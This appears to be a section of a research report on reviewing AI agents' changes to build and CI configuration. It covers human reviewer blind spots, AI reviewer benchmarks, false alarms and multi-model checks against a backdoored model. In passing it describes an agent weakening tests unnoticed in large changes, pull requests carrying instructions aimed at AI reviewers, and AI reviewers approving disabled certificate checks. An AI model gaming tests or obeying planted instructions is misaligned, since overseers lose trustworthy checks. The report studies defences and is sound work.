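Controlled experiments suggest that reviewers often miss flaws they are capable of finding. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code with two planted vulnerabilities; 37% found the first and 53% the second. When the researchers told developers to look for security problems, their odds of finding a vulnerability were eight times higher. Of those not told to do so, 79% missed an outdated method of protecting passwords, which one participant called "very obvious". They most often said that they lacked knowledge or were focused on other things.

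*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which many developers missed a well-known, easy-to-spot vulnerability. When the researchers told other developers that the change contained a vulnerability, a significant share of them found it.

These results suggest a simple improvement to owner rules. The review request for a workflow change could include specific questions, such as whether the change adds an outside component, widens a permission or downloads anything. However, the experiments used application code, and every participant had a real flaw to find. A workflow owner who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may be less alert.

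Reviewers seem to give build files less useful attention than other code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites a 2015 study at Microsoft that found fewer useful review comments on build and configuration files.

Automated checks don't seem to make up for this. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that reviewers looked first at the program's own code 74% of the time, and that automated testing didn't correct this bias. The more of the program a change touched, the more likely reviewers were to overlook its tests. An agent that weakens a test in a large change therefore has a good chance of going unnoticed. The study doesn't show that passing checks make people read less, but some developers worry that AI review has a similar effect. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one warned that colleagues may assume the bot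 would have mentioned any other problem.

### The cost in delay

In Soualhi and Suleiman's larger dataset, agents' combined changes to application code and infrastructure took a median of 49.8 hours to merge when people reviewed them. In the smaller dataset, the median was 15.6 hours. Silent merges took about half an hour.

Most of that difference is probably waiting time, and maintainers may also choose to review the more difficult changes. A compulsory rule would add some delay, but not necessarily two days. It would affect only a small share of agents' pull requests, though more if it also covered dependency lists.

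Lulla and colleagues found no general slowdown when projects adopted CODEOWNERS. Merge times jumped in 17% of repositories and dropped in 18%, with no clear change in the rest. Naming at least two owners for each file should help avoid delays, because GitHub accepts an approval from any one of them. This matters most for urgent security fixes, which shouldn't have to wait for an absent owner.

Requiring approval for every test run is harder to justify, because an agent may need many runs to finish a task and would have to wait for each approval. A team can avoid most of this delay by requiring approval only for workflows that use secrets.

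### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers are fast and have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed, but the agents weren't told this. They could explore the project's files, and they succeeded if one of their five most important comments identified the bug.

The best success rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in five months of 2026. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. A review took about ten minutes and cost roughly $3. More capable models have come out since, so the current rate is probably higher.

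The study calculates that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but no team achieved this in a test. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the benchmark, and the researchers added those the agent found in the other half. The calculation assumes that people would review just as carefully alongside an AI reviewer. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that gives some reason to doubt this. In it, AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to more minor problems but didn't help them find more serious ones or save time.

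#### Why build files may be harder

The benchmark gives little direct information about build configuration because the researchers excluded comments on files other than source code when they collected bugs from review discussions. They warn that results may differ for projects with a lot of configuration.

Some of the agents' weaknesses would probably matter more in reviews of build configuration. They did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as a new feature that includes a workflow edit. They also did much worse when the bug wasn't visible in the changed lines, and whether a workflow edit is dangerous often depends on secrets and settings stored elsewhere. In two large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, the agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower.

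When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but misjudged the code. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and identified the bug in 56.2%. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

The bugs in this benchmark were honest mistakes, whereas an attacker would write a reassuring description on purpose. There seem to be no published figures for how many malicious build changes AI reviewers catch. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, AI reviewers approved instructions to disable certificate checks, which is a warning, but the experiments were too small to give a rate.

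A malicious pull request can also contain instructions aimed at the AI reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection, but concedes that no complete defence against this manipulation exists. OWASP says that an AI's approval shouldn't replace a human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that practitioners disagree about the effect of full automation on quality and security. Few people can review build scripts well even now, and the paper warns that people may lose the skill to review code if they stop practising it.

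#### False alarms

Yang and colleagues counted only known bugs, so their results don't show how many of the other comments were wrong. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) gives these figures for two smaller models on 50 real pull requests in which people had listed 136 issues. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 56 correct comments and 116 false ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 30 correct and 55 false. Some of the "false" comments may have described real problems missing from the list, and newer models may do better. One of the researchers works for a company that makes an AI review tool.

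Two false alarms for every real problem may be tolerable in ordinary review, but the ratio gets much worse when real problems are rare. Suppose one workflow change in 1,000 is harmful, and an AI reviewer catches 72% of harmful changes but also objects to 10% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 72%.) Only about one objection in 140 would then be correct. A team that let such a reviewer block merges would soon start overriding it.

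Written rules can help an AI reviewer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at a company where developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when the suggestions were based on human-written specifications. Some build faults can be caught without AI. An ordinary program can check that every outside component has a commit hash or that no dependency has a wildcard version, and it gives the same answer every time. The AI reviewer can then concentrate on questions that need judgement, such as why a change to the login page also edits the release workflow.

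### Several models checking each other

If one model has a backdoor, a model from an unrelated developer probably doesn't have the same one. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes a defence based on this idea. Several models each write a solution to the same task, then measure how natural the others' solutions look.

The measure uses tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A model gives every token a probability based on the text before it. Let L(c, M) be the average log probability per token that model M gives to solution c. With n models, the score of a solution is

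score(c) = −(sum of L(c, M) over the other models) / (n − 1).

The team uses the solution with the lowest score, which is the one the other models rate as most natural. A passage that only the tampered model would write should raise the score of that model's solution.

McDanel states that the models must have different origins and that the malicious part must be large compared with the whole, because the score is an average. The second condition is a serious problem for build configuration. Suppose ordinary tokens have a log probability of −0.5 and five suspicious ones have −10. In a 20-token snippet, those five raise the score from 0.5 to about 2.9. In a 1,000-token workflow file, they raise it only to 0.55.

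The method could even favour the less safe line, the one with a tag instead of a commit hash. A tag such as `v45` would usually be more predictable to other models because it is common in public workflows, while a hash is a long string that looks random. McDanel's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

#### Shared blind spots

Models from different developers often learn from similar data and can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

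*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even higher figure, 87%. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. These were multiple-choice tests, where models sometimes pick the same wrong answer by chance, so the percentages don't carry over directly to code review.

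The legal test does show why a majority vote is a poor rule for reviewing build files. If one model flags a bad line and 14 don't, the majority approves the change. *The End of Code Review* proposes requiring every AI reviewer to approve a change, so one objection stops it. This rule makes better use of the differences between models, but a false alarm from any of them also holds up the merge.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured what a second reviewer adds, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. The total would have been about 64% if the two models' misses had been unrelated, so they missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

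The mixed pair's gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and Song found no significant difference between the two approaches. Only about three in ten of the models' findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults.

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that using different models adds little. Together, reviews from three different models found 66.8% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, while three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0%. A single GPT-5.6 Sol review, prompted for a more complete list, found 71.3% at a much lower cost.

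Kumar and colleagues report that in 19 of 150 samples, none of their five models found anything. They also report that adding a second model's findings reduced the share of bugs found. This can't happen if the findings are simply combined, so the result probably reflects an error or a different way of counting.

To catch ordinary mistakes, a team should probably use the best reviewer it can afford and ask for a full list of the problems it finds before paying for several different reviewers. Protection against a tampered model is a better reason to use models from unrelated developers, but that benefit is untested. The comparison with diverse double-compiling is also loose, because that test has one exact correct output, whereas two AI reviewers can disagree for many harmless reasons and a person has to decide which one is right.

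### Configuration that is easier to review

A team can also make bad lines easier to see by keeping fewer generated files in the repository, since hardly anyone reads them. If the project needs such a file, a CI job can regenerate it from its source and reject the pull request if the two versions differ, so reviewers only have to read the source. As with other checks, the pull request must not be able to change that job.

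Lockfiles need a different approach, because projects can't do without them. Suppose an agent adds a chart to the Hello World page, and the lockfile changes by 2,400 lines. A tool can compare the old and new lockfiles and summarise the difference:

- three new packages, one of which has an install script
- one package updated from 3.0.2 to 3.0.3
- one package that now comes from a different address.

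A reviewer can check this in a minute or two, and the new address stands out. The summary should come from the lockfile, not the agent's description.

Declarative formats also make configuration easier to review. A declarative file lists the result the team wants, such as a set of packages, and leaves the steps to a standard tool. A shell script contains the steps, so a reviewer has to work out what they do together. A program can also check a declarative file against simple rules much more reliably than it can check a script.

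The format alone doesn't guarantee this. CI workflows use YAML, which looks declarative, but their steps can contain any shell command. Some projects also need custom steps that no standard format covers. Moving those steps into a short script with a named owner at least keeps them in one place.

Teams can also require agents to put changes to workflows and build scripts in a separate pull request. The build's owner then sees a small change with one purpose. This won't always work, because some features need a matching change to the build, and splitting the two can leave the project temporarily broken.

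The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. AI reviewers find more bugs in small changes that contain only one kind of file, and earlier research found that human reviewers' comments are more useful on smaller changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more planted flaws in a dependency summary than in a raw lockfile. The experiment would be fairly simple, but these measures take little enough effort that a team needn't wait for the result.
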